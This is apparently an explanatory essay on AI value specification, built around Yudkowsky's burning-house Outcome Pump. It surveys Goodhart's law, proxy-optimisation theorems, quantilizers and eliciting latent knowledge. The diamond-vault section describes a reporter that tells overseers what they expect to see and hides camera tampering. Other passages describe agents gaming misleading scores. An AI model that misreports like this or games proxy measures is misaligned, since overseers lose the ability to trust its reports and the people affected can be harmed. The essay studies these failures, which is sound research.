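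A black-and-white image 256 pixels wide and 256 high has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 such images. Each possible rule divides those images into positive and negative examples, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Any realistic set of examples would leave a vast number of rules that fit it, so the machine has to rely on a built-in preference for some rules over others.

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with a story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. It classified all the researchers' photographs correctly, including those they held back for testing, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The photographs with tanks had come from cloudy days and those without from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Yudkowsky warned that the story might not be true. Hibbard replied in 2006 that it showed a failure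 of intelligence, and that he had never claimed such primitive networks would be enough for a superintelligent machine.

Hibbard's charge of inconsistency is not quite fair to the original scenario. A machine may later learn what people mean by happiness, but its designers will already have hard-wired its motive, using a recogniser that a simpler machine learned from limited examples. His revised proposal is harder to dismiss, because the machine's idea of happiness can improve along with its other abilities. Yudkowsky answered that a machine rewarded for human agreement might mass-produce objects that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" The machine would then need to distinguish a real person's informed agreement from an imitation, so it would face the original problem again, with agreement in place of happiness.

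In the same email, Hibbard asked critics to assume that his machine would give a dead person the lowest possible happiness score, so that it would have no incentive to kill unhappy people. A rule like that would have counted against the gas explosion, as long as the machine recognised the mother's body as a dead person.

### The guarded diamond

A diamond is simpler than a happy person, and people would rarely disagree about whether a diamond is still in a room. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, show that it may still be hard to train a machine to report whether the diamond is there. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and equipment that protect a diamond from thieves. An AI operates the equipment. Its predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the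 predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions they would approve.

Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. They might include replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera, and the footage would look the same as if the diamond were safe. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it couldn't correctly predict the footage that follows. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on simple cases in which they are confident of the answer.

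The problem is that two very different reporters could pass this training. A *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's model and converts the result into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the translator looks for the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the footage would believe and gives that as its answer.

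The translator and the simulator give the same answers whenever people can tell what has happened. When a thief has taken the diamond and left a convincing picture of it in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is still there. If the people who label the training cases make mistakes, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

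Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the translator and, for each, describe a case in which it could fail. One way is to penalise complicated reporters, on the grounds that a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning while a translator needs only a few concepts. But if the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, even counting the people in a room might require a very long translation, and imitating a human observer could be simpler.

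Another approach is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the footage with what really happened. The operator knows tricks that an observer would miss. However, a reporter could pass this test by simulating an observer thorough enough to check for every trick a person could think of. The reporter would still miss an attack that relied on physics no person understood.

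These are deliberately worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it would fail. They do not claim to know which reporter would result from training. They doubt that an AI will think entirely in terms of unfamiliar physics, and worry more about a confused mixture of human and alien concepts. They were also unsure whether matching the two models accounted for 50% of the remaining problem or 5%.

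In 2021 they hoped to make significant progress within a year towards either solving the problem or clearly understanding why it was hard. Friedl (2026) and four co-authors were still working to state the problem precisely, using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's decisions, information and goals affect one another.

A user who watched the rescue through a camera would be in the same position as the owner of the diamond. Footage of the mother sitting upright on a bench across the street would look like success, whether she was resting there or the robot had propped up her body.

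### Concepts in learned models

All these problems would be easier if machines tended to learn the same concepts as people. *Natural Latents* (2025), part of a line of work associated with Wentworth, investigates when this must happen. Given two agents that have learned about the same environment but use different latent variables, it gives mathematical conditions under which one agent can be certain that its latent variables are functions of the other's, so a translation exists. The result still holds if the variables satisfy the conditions only approximately.

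*Natural Latents* also claims ample empirical evidence that different minds converge on the same concepts. People must share many concepts, or they couldn't communicate, and present-day neural networks appear to contain a lot of structure that people can interpret. This is encouraging in the mother's case, since one would expect different minds to share a concept like "living human body". But the theorems apply only to concepts that meet the conditions, and somebody would have to show that this one does. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026), a post by a newcomer to this work, complains that the work has too few detailed examples and connects the mathematics to them too loosely.

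Tests of what a model can do may also be misleading. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues point out in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) that many benchmarks for language models are exams designed for people. A short exam can test whether a person understands a concept because people tend to misunderstand it in a limited number of ways, which the questions can detect. A language model might misunderstand it in a way no person would and still answer every question correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*. By the same reasoning, a robot that could pick the user's mother out of a hundred photographs might still have a concept of her that differed from the user's when applied in a fire.

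Researchers have not agreed on what would count as better evidence. The preprint *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) notes that people have asked the same question about animals and infants, who may also behave as if they understand something without understanding it.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky described the main problem as one of communication, because no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category such as "good". Machines that reliably learned such boundaries from examples would weaken that argument more than the one in his burning-house essay. In a note added to that essay in 2024, he wrote that it concerns how much information it takes to specify what a machine should want, not what a superintelligence would be unable to understand. A rescue robot might have an excellent concept of a living person and still pursue a goal that refers only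 to a body.

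## What a distance measure leaves out

Suppose the rescue machine senses the world accurately, has found the right woman and has no reason to tamper with its goal. If the rescue still goes wrong, the fault lies in the choice to score distance.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against the distance rule has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The rule scores one variable, the distance from the mother to the building's centre.
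2. Some of the futures within the machine's power are bad and score at least as high as the rescue the user has in mind.
3. The machine selects futures by their scores.
4. So the machine may select a bad future.

Apart from a penalty for futures in which the user presses the panic button, the Outcome Pump's function scores only the distance |x − c|. Yudkowsky lists some of the user's preferences that this omits. The user wants the mother healthy as well as alive, so a rescue that leaves her horribly burned is worse than one that leaves her unhurt. Her state of mind matters too, so rescue by a fireman is better than being seized by a giant purple monster, though the monster is better than the fire. A wormhole that dropped her on a desert island would be better than death but worse than an ordinary life among people she knows. The user would give up the family dog to save her, but would rather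 not have to.

Scoring a single variable can be enough. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of chess. If we ignore draws, the designer can assign 1 to a win, −1 to a loss and 0 to every other position. The rule needs no term for keeping the queen, because the player cares about the queen only as far as it helps to win.

The distance rule lacks this protection. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the condition under which such a rule can fail. Write r_P for the proxy score, y\* for the outcome people would judge best, and y_bad for an outcome they would judge bad. Maximising the proxy can go wrong if

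r_P(y_bad) > r_P(y\*)

In the earlier illustration, the explosion scores 100 and the firefighter's rescue scores 30. Whether the condition holds depends on the building and the machine as well as on the rule. If there were no gas main and the machine could only carry people, the future with the greatest distance might be pleasant. Yudkowsky expects this to stop being true as the machine's abilities grow. A nuclear weapon would put the mother further away than a gas explosion, and a more powerful device could fling her body out of the Solar System. A more intelligent machine might find a method that no person would think of, just as no chimpanzee would think of a nuclear weapon.

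A bad outcome can also cause trouble when it scores below the best one. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* considers machines that learn by gradually shifting towards outputs with above-average scores. If a bad output starts out more likely than the best one, and its score lies between the current average and the best, the machine can stall near it. A robot in training might spend a long time moving people to the back bedroom, because it is further from the centre than the hallway, before learning to use the front door.

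Any machine built to maximise the score selects futures by their scores. The Outcome Pump does so less strictly, because each future's likelihood also matters. This is one reason the conclusion is only that the machine *may* select a bad future.

A measure can match people's values in almost every state and still lead an agent to the worst one. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People give a value of 0.9 to the setting that lets both trains run straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the settings that divert one train, and 0 to the setting that makes them collide. The agent's measure matches the first three values but gives the collision a 1, so the agent makes the trains collide. Cross and colleagues prove that a measure like this, wrong about only one state,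 exists for any world with a finite number of states, none of which people regard as perfect.

They also point out that they have shown only that such functions exist, not how often training would produce them. A function that agreed with people about everything except train crashes would be a strange result, but distance from a burning building is a plausible thing to score.

### A bad end and a bad route

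The gas explosion leaves the mother in a bad final state, so the user could ask for a better one. In *Value is Complex and Fragile*, after more than a dozen failed attempts, the user asks for the mother to be sitting comfortably in a chair beside them within ten minutes, with no physical or mental damage. All thirteen firemen then rush into the house at once. One happens to find her quickly and puts her in the chair, and the others die or suffer crippling injuries. The mother's final state is exactly what the user asked for, but the way she was rescued caused the harm.

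A history of the world is the sequence of its states, h = (s₀, s₁, …, s_T). A function of the final state, s_T, gives the same score to any two histories that end in the same state. The user's request depends only on the part of s_T that describes the mother. A calm rescue, in which one fireman went in and twelve waited outside, would therefore satisfy the request only as well as any other history that leaves the mother in the same final state.

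A function of the whole final state could count the dead firemen if its author had thought to include them, since they are still dead when the mother sits down. Other differences between routes leave little or no trace in the final state. Yudkowsky asks whether the user would exchange a convicted murderer's life for the mother's, and whether it matters if the murderer dies trying to save her "from the goodness of his heart". The murderer might volunteer, or somebody might force him in at gunpoint, and he could die on the same stairs either way. Most people would judge the two histories very differently, yet everything anyone would think to record about the final state could be the same.

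A function over whole histories, U(s₀, …, s_T), can distinguish the volunteer from the man at gunpoint and count an injury that has healed by the end. But there are too many histories for anyone to score one by one. A world with 100 possible states has 100 possible endings but 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible histories of ten steps. Yudkowsky warns that a user who keeps adding judgements about particular events will end up with a giant lookup table that covers every possible path through time. He compares this to programming a chess machine by listing a move for every possible position.

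A short rule can cover many histories. The user could subtract 1,000 points for every injury at any step, which would favour the calm rescue over the rush. But this rule would subtract as much for a grazed knee as for a crushed skull, and it would give no weight to whether the murderer had a choice. The user would have to foresee what will matter along the way as well as at the end.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, come to a similar conclusion mathematically. They call an objective *consequentialist* if it scores outcomes, and they allow an outcome to be a whole trajectory of observations. The designer has a true reward function, r\*, but the machine maximises a proxy, r̂, that it constructs from a message of *k* bits. The message must be at least as long as the amount of information the proxy contains about the true function:

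k ≥ I(r\*; r̂)

One argument concerns settings where nearly all possible outcomes are worth much less to the designer than leaving things as they are. Under its conditions, virtually any fixed consequentialist objective leads a sufficiently capable machine to catastrophe, unless the designer supplies more information than is practical. Scoring trajectories instead of final states therefore does not solve the problem by itself.

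Marklund and colleagues contrast these objectives with *deontological* ones, which evaluate the machine's actions directly, as when designers train it to imitate people. A machine that imitated firefighters would have no reason to ignite the gas main, but it could perform only the rescues that firefighters know how to perform. Marklund and colleagues think the great promise of superintelligence is that it could do things people do not know how to do.

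### Attributes the measure does not mention

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, investigated what happens to the things a measure omits. Their model describes the world by a list of attributes, each of which a person would like to be as high as possible. It makes these assumptions:

- The person's utility is continuous, and it rises whenever any attribute rises.
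- The attributes compete for limited resources. A state *s* is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and raising any attribute raises *C*.
- Each attribute has a floor, below which it cannot fall.
- The machine's proxy rises with every attribute it mentions, but it leaves at least one out.
- The machine keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can get, or it raises the proxy without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in their first theorem that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score, so the state would not be final. They note that this result is not surprising and need not be bad, because the minimum may be acceptable.

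Their second theorem identifies when the result is bad. It requires, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every *u*, the possible states with utility of at least *u* must form a compact set.) Optimising the proxy will then eventually reduce the person's utility to any given level, however low, provided that an unmentioned attribute has a low enough minimum. This holds whatever method of optimisation the machine uses. Diminishing returns can create the necessary conditions, because each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less utility as that attribute rises.

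For example, suppose two goods, *a* and *b*, share 10 units. Their true value is ln a + ln b, but the proxy counts only *a*. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more slowly as a quantity grows and falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero.

| *a* (the proxy) | *b* | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

(The example departs slightly from the model, which requires utility to be defined everywhere, while the logarithm of zero is undefined.)

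Between 1 and 5, every increase in the proxy also increases the true value. Testing the proxy only in this range would reveal no problem, and a measure that counted both goods would pass the same test. Early success is therefore no evidence that the measure will keep working.

How much an early test reveals about a measure's errors depends on whether they affect common or rare outcomes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies in a model with a few possible outputs. The true reward averages 0.3085 before any selection. One proxy overrates bad outputs that are initially rare. As selection by this proxy becomes stronger, the true reward rises to about 0.680 and then falls towards 0.100. The other proxy makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and the true reward falls from the start. Gas explosions are rare, so distance could look like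 an excellent measure of safety over a thousand ordinary rescues.

The damage also depends on how low the neglected attributes can fall. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system recommends online content, and its designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. If none of them can fall below zero and the proxy is the sum of ad revenue and engagement quality, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each of those two and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. An equal split would give 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. The minimum of zero limits the loss, whereas the logarithm in the table can fall indefinitely.

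In the burning house, the lowest possible value for the mother's life is death, which is low enough to matter to the user. The assumption that the attributes always compete is more doubtful. An ambulance could take her ten kilometres, much further than the gas main explosion would throw her, and deliver her alive. If an ambulance were available, the distance rule would rank it above the explosion. Life and distance compete only when the machine has no way left to increase both, either because there is no time to fetch an ambulance or because the machine has already increased the distance so much that only a rocket could take her further.

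The theorem also assumes that the person never changes the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can guarantee improvement, provided that the person always chooses the attributes that matter most at that moment and the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. An explosion fails the last condition because it happens too fast for anyone to revise the proxy.

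A more thorough designer might try to mention every attribute. According to Cross and colleagues, Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only proxies that leave something out. A proxy could respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the true function. Cross and colleagues examine measures that rise with all the right attributes but may trade them off at the wrong rate. For worlds in which every attribute has limits, they prove that such a proxy can hold utility down to a given level if there is an *optimising state* (one in which no attribute can rise without another falling) that people value at that level or lower. In one of their examples, a restaurant agent whose goal includes both meals served and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

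Suppose the user of the rescue machine added the mother's health, *H*, on a scale from 0 to 100:

U = |x − c| + w·H

With *w* set to 1, a rescue that leaves her in perfect health thirty metres away scores 130 and the hundred-metre explosion scores 100, so the machine now chooses the rescue. But an explosion that threw her two hundred metres would score 200, and for any fixed weight, a large enough distance outweighs her health.

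The weight is hard to choose because the user doesn't value distance for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how badly a machine can go wrong if its designer rewards it for something that is only a means. Van Roy uses the same example. An agent waits for a long time in an ordinary state, passes through a stepping stone that costs 1 point, reaches a goal worth *M* points, and starts again. Suppose *M* is 20 and a full circuit takes 100 steps. The agent earns an average of

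(20 − 1) / 100 = 0.19

points per step. Now suppose the designer notices that the stepping stone leads to the goal, and gives it a reward of M/20, or 1 point, instead of the cost. By this measure a full circuit earns 0.21 points per step, but staying on the stepping stone earns 1. The agent stays there permanently, and its true average is −1, the worst possible. Distance from the fire is the user's stepping stone to safety, and a machine that gets points for distance itself has no reason to go on to the safety.

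### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen, expanding on Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

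In the *regressional* variant, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing a high proxy value also tends to choose a large error. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the tallest player is unlikely to be the best. Among ordinary rescues, the one that takes the mother furthest from the fire may not be the safest. *Goodhart Taxonomy* considers this the most benign variant, because the option with the highest proxy value is still the best bet. Regressional error does not explain the explosion, which is far worse than an ordinary rescue.

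The *extremal* variant, in which the proxy reaches values so extreme that the situation no longer resembles those in which people saw it track the goal, fits the explosion best. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures. In 600 the mother stays indoors and dies. In 390 somebody takes her between twenty and forty metres away and she lives, and in the other 10 an explosion throws her more than sixty metres and kills her. She survives in 390 of the 400 futures in which she ends up outside, or 97.5%, but in none of those in which she ends up more than sixty metres away. The explosions are too rare to change the overall correlation between distance and survival much.

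Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a *change in regime*, because distance and survival are related differently at extreme values. They distinguish it from *model insufficiency*, in which one relationship holds throughout but the designer has approximated it too crudely. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones, since a system's behaviour may change sharply, with little or no warning, as it gets more powerful.

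In the *causal* variant, something raises the proxy without going through whatever connects it to the goal. Distance helps directly by getting the mother away from the flames, but much of its connection with survival comes from careful rescuers, who increase both. An explosion produces distance without a rescuer. According to *Goodhart Taxonomy*, however, the causal variant disappears if one only selects worlds with a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise it. The Outcome Pump only undoes futures and never lights the gas, so by this test its failure is extremal. A robot that lit the gas itself would be intervening, so its failure could also be causal.

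In the *adversarial* variant, somebody with different goals exploits the measure. Nobody in Yudkowsky's story does this, though a private fire crew might if the user offered to pay it by the metre. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding the snakes.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional variant doesn't resemble what Goodhart's law was originally about, and that any definition broad enough to include it is very broad. This objection has some force in the house example, where a slightly inefficient rescue and a fatal explosion would both count as examples of the same law.

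El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a *weak* Goodhart's law, under which pushing the measure too far does nothing for the goal, from a *strong* one, under which it does harm. They prove that which of the two applies depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between goal and measure, meaning how likely very large discrepancies are. Long tails make it more likely that optimising the measure will be counterproductive. There is a limit to how safe the mother can be but none to her distance from the building, so the discrepancy can be enormous in the few futures where something violent happens.

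## How hard the machine optimises

Gas explosions are rare, so the Outcome Pump will only produce one if it favours large distances strongly enough to make up for that rarity. Yudkowsky doesn't say what reset chances the user set for the burning house, but he describes the device precisely enough for a reader to work out its rule and calculate how strongly it must favour distance to blow up the building.

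### The Outcome Pump's rule

Let pᵢ be the probability that future *i* would happen if nobody used the device. These probabilities together make up the *base distribution*. Let rᵢ be the *reset probability*, the chance that the device undoes future *i* once it has occurred, and call 1 − rᵢ the keep probability. In a single run of events, future *i* occurs and stays in place with probability pᵢ(1 − rᵢ). Adding this up over all futures gives the chance, *K*, that the device keeps whatever happens in a run:

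K = Σ pⱼ(1 − rⱼ)

Otherwise time resets and everything starts again with the same odds. The device may keep future *i* in the first run, in the second run after one reset, in the third after two, and so on. The final probability of future *i* is therefore

pᵢ(1 − rᵢ) × [1 + (1 − K) + (1 − K)² + …] = pᵢ(1 − rᵢ) / K

Because *K* is the same for every future, a future's new probability is proportional to its base probability times its keep probability. In the essay, physicists say that futures containing a reset never happen. This changes the interpretation but not the relative odds of the remaining futures.

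Yudkowsky gives two sets of figures that can be used as a check. In one, the device resets 99% of the time when a coin lands heads and 1% of the time when it lands tails. The weights are ½ × 0.01 for heads and ½ × 0.99 for tails, so the odds are 99 to 1 in favour of tails, as he states.

His other figures concern the mysterious machine that dispenses money. He suggests a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100. The Outcome Pump then keeps $10 once in 100 million times and $100 once in 10 million, which makes $100 only ten times more likely relative to $10. If $10 was a thousand times more likely than $100 without the Outcome Pump, it is still a hundred times more likely with it. The user could get the same result by always keeping $100 and keeping $10 one time in ten. To get the largest sum available, the user needs the probability of keeping a sum to rise faster with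 its size than the probability of the machine dispensing it falls.

The long strings of nines also make the device run many more times. It needs 1/K runs on average, which here is between 10 million and 100 million. A future in which the device breaks always stays in place, so if it had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking in each run, a breakdown would be at least ten times as likely as a normal result. This fits the mechanical failures Yudkowsky describes.

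### Three futures for the burning house

Suppose the burning house has only three possible futures. The figures here are invented:

- The mother stays inside, 5 metres from the centre, with a base probability of 90%.
- Somebody rescues her and sets her down 30 metres away, with a base probability of 9.99%.
- An explosion throws her 100 metres, with a base probability of 0.01%.

The user prefers larger distances, but can express this preference in many ways. The keep probability might be proportional to the distance, or to its cube, or to some higher power. The user could also choose a cut-off, and keep every future in which she is more than 20 metres away and no other. The rule derived above gives these results:

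| Keep probability | Stays inside | Rescued | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every future | 90% | 9.99% | 0.01% |
| Proportional to distance | 59.9% | 39.9% | 0.13% |
| Proportional to distance cubed | 3.9% | 92.7% | 3.4% |
| Proportional to the sixth power of distance | 0.008% | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| Proportional to the tenth power of distance | Almost 0 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 1 beyond 20 metres, 0 otherwise | 0 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

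Every setting except the first is a request for her to be further from the fire. With the weakest preference for distance, she will probably burn. A stronger preference makes a rescue very likely, and an even stronger one makes the explosion almost certain. According to *Embedded Agency*, the variants of Goodhart's law tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimisation, and the extremal variant, in which a measure fails at unusual values, appears after the regressional and causal ones. In the table, the extremal failure takes over between the cube and the sixth power.

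The cut-off works well because it treats all distances beyond 20 metres the same. A rescue and an explosion both pass, so the device leaves their relative odds at 999 to 1. No keep probability can exceed 1, so the device can't raise a future's probability above pᵢ/*K*. With the cut-off, *K* is 0.1 and the explosion becomes ten times as likely. With the tenth power, and a keep probability of 1 at 100 metres, *K* is about 0.0001 and the explosion becomes nearly 10,000 times as likely.

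A pure maximiser always takes the option with the highest score. It would choose the explosion whether the base probability were 0.01% or one in a trillion, as long as it could cause it. How rarely gas mains explode on their own makes no difference to the choice of a robot that can light the gas itself.

### The dispute over the odds

Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe with a device like the Outcome Pump. Commenters on his essay disagreed about whether this follows. One objected that people escape from burning buildings much more often than buildings explode and hurl them out, so the device will blow up the building only if the user's function strongly favours that over a rescue. On this view, only requests for very improbable things are dangerous.

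The objector compared two requests. In the first, the device resets with probability 0.999999 unless the mother is more than 100 metres away in five seconds. The second lowers the probability to 0.999 and allows twenty minutes. Nobody can carry her that far in five seconds, so the first request leaves little besides strange events such as an explosion. The second allows time for an ambulance. If there is a 10% chance that an ambulance takes her far enough, that outcome has a weight of 0.1 and everything else has a combined weight of 0.9 × 0.001, so she leaves in the ambulance about 99% of the time.

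Others replied that the device samples from what could physically happen next, given the exact arrangement of matter when the user presses Enter, and not from anyone's expectations about fires. If events over the next few minutes are already almost settled, the device has to find a tiny random disturbance that grows into a large effect. One reader guessed that a little extra heat in the right place, setting off a chain reaction, would be a more likely disturbance than whatever would bring the fire engine five minutes early.

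The objector's supporters weren't convinced that physics favours explosions. They argued that brains are also sensitive to small changes, so the device might make a firefighter decide to set out sooner, or make the mother jump. It might also corrupt the sensor, which would count as success without moving her. Neither side could calculate these probabilities. The reader who expected an explosion admitted to having no proof, and the original objector conceded that the building might explode if chance has very little influence over five minutes.

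In the story, nobody is near enough to hear a shout, so a rescue is less likely than in burning buildings generally, which gives the sceptics of rescue some support. Suppose the chance of a rescue is one in a million and the chance of an explosion is one in 10,000. Then the sensible-looking 20-metre cut-off leads to an explosion 99% of the time. The objector is still right about a narrower claim, that a request that would come true fairly often anyway can't make a disaster much more likely. But the user has to know the real odds to recognise such a request.

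Another reader asked whether the fault lies in the sampler rather than the wish, since a machine that samples from a bizarre, inhuman distribution could be expected to produce bizarre results. The reply was that physics is itself such a distribution, and that a highly capable AI would also have to work within physical constraints more than human ones. But the question suggests that a designer who can't perfect the wish might instead choose what the machine samples from, which the Outcome Pump's user can't do.

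### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed this idea in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. Her machine, a *quantilizer*, ranks its possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, *q*. The pick follows a base distribution over actions, which might represent how likely a person is to take each one. If D(a) is the base probability of action *a*, the quantilizer takes it with probability

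Q(a) = D(a)/q if *a* is in the top fraction *q*, and 0 otherwise.

An action that straddles the boundary gets the remaining probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) adds a rule that divides this probability among equally ranked actions in proportion to their base probabilities.

A quantilizer with *q* = 1 simply imitates the base distribution, and one with *q* close to 0 behaves almost like a maximiser restricted to the actions that the base distribution contains. In between, it takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Now let C(a) be a cost that the utility function fails to count, such as the mother's death, and assume that it is never negative. Then

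Σ Q(a) · C(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) · C(a)

The expected hidden harm is at most 1/*q* times the base level, which is ten times when *q* is 0.1 and a hundred times when *q* is 0.01. This holds even if the designer doesn't know what the utility function leaves out. Taylor also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy with this guarantee. A strategy that takes some action *a* with probability greater than *D*(*a*)/*q* would exceed the limit on harm if all the hidden harm came from that action. Among strategies that keep every action within *D*(*a*)/*q*, none can score higher than one that takes the top-ranked actions as often as that allows, as a quantilizer does.

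In the house example, suppose a rescue robot's base distribution gives 90% to leaving the mother where she is, 9.99% to carrying her out, and 0.01% to igniting the gas. With *q* = 0.1, the top tenth consists of carrying her out and igniting the gas, so the robot ignites the gas 0.1% of the time and carries her out otherwise. With *q* = 0.0001, the top fraction contains only igniting the gas, so the robot always does it. In both cases, the explosion is 1/*q* times as likely as under the base distribution, which is the largest increase the guarantee allows.

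The robot with *q* = 0.1 gets the same odds as the Outcome Pump with a 20-metre cut-off, because both keep the best tenth of what was going to happen. But the Outcome Pump reweights entire futures, including accidents, while a quantilizer samples only its own actions, so the robot can't make a gas main fail by luck. Its designer can also base D on what people do, which the user of the Outcome Pump cannot. If D is based on firefighters who would ignite the gas once in a billion rescues, the robot with *q* = 0.1 would do so at most once in 100 million.

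*Embedded Agency* explains the appeal with a heap of apples. If the heap is large and only one apple is rotten, a random pick is very likely to be safe, even if you haven't inspected any. Someone who searches as hard as possible for the highest-scoring apple might end up with a bad one.

Quantilizers refine an older idea called *satisficing*, in which a machine accepts any action that is good enough. A satisficing robot whose goal is to travel at least 20 metres might consider actions in any order and choose the explosion because it came up first. It might also build a maximiser to do the job, since that would be an effective way to reach the threshold. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would rarely do this if handing the job to a maximiser were very unlikely under the base distribution.

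### What the guarantee requires

The designer has to choose *q* without knowing the numbers in the example. At *q* = 0.5, the robot leaves the mother inside 80% of the time. Lowering *q* to 0.1 makes a rescue almost certain. Lowering it further to 0.01 makes the explosion ten times more likely, at 1%, without preventing any more deaths by fire. The best setting depends on how often the base distribution produces a good rescue, which is hard to know for a task nobody has done before.

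The limit set by the guarantee is also a multiple of the base distribution's own cost. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a post on GreaterWrong, points out that nobody knows how to write down a distribution of trustworthy actions. The obvious substitute is a generative model, which learns to imitate examples of human behaviour. The designer could ask it to continue a description of what a good person would do to accomplish the task, but it might occasionally imitate someone who only believes they are good. A reader of the post adds that the guarantee disappears if an action's hidden cost has no upper limit. Strictly, the formula needs only a known limit on the average cost of ordinary actions, but nobody can be confident of that limit if one rare action could do unlimited damage.

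The same post describes a trade-off between power and safety. If the quantilizer samples the model once, it acts like a random good person, who is unlikely to take over the world or to solve an unsolved problem in quantum chemistry. If it samples many times and keeps the best result, it may imitate a biologist on the best day of their life, but it also becomes more likely to imitate something that isn't human. Sampling is also inefficient, since picking the best action in 10,000 takes roughly 10,000 samples and yields only about 13 bits of selection. The post concludes that quantilizing adds little to the underlying model. A commenter replied that quantilizing was only meant to be safer than other ways of pursuing a goal, not to make generative models safer.

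The guarantee weakens further when the robot makes a sequence of choices. *Explained simply quantilizers* gives the example of trading stocks on separate days, where correlations between the days can multiply into something worse. If a robot with *q* = 0.1 quantilizes ten successive choices separately, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as in the base distribution. An explosion that takes ten slightly unusual steps to arrange can therefore be much more likely than the factor of ten suggests. Quantilizing over complete plans would restore the original limit, but the robot would then need a trustworthy distribution over those plans.

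The assumption that hidden costs are never negative matters more than it may seem. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the explicit reward that the machine receives and an implicit reward that its designer never wrote down. The machine also has demonstrations by people, and these are good enough if their average implicit reward is not below some level, −k. When the implicit reward can only be zero or negative, so that the explicit measure overestimates performance, a quantilizer's expected performance is at least

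(average explicit reward) − k/q

and no other strategy offers a better guarantee. When the explicit measure can only underestimate performance by an unlimited amount, and overestimate it by a limited one, the best guarantee comes from pure optimisation or pure imitation. When it can be wrong without limit in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

For example, suppose half of the demonstrated rescues cover a short distance and have a hidden benefit of 10, because the rescuers move carefully. The other half cover a long distance and do hidden harm of 10. These hidden effects average zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 chooses only from the long-distance half, so it causes a harm of 10 every time.

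Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a misleading score: a car that got points for being further to the right, a hopping robot that got points for leaning forward, and a pinball game in which players could trap the ball to collect points. The quantilizers learned by imitating the higher-scoring human demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning got high scores but poor true performance on all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. Compared with plain imitation of all the demonstrations, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did substantially better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two, including the pinball game, the only task in which the theory guaranteed anything. The programs only approximated a true quantilizer, since they had samples of human play and not the distribution behind it.

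### Staying close to a trained model

Developers of language models commonly limit optimisation in a different way. They start with a model trained to imitate text, then use reinforcement learning to raise its reward, and often subtract a penalty for drifting from the original. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a base distribution *p* and a new distribution *q* is

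KL = Σ q(i) · ln(q(i)/p(i))

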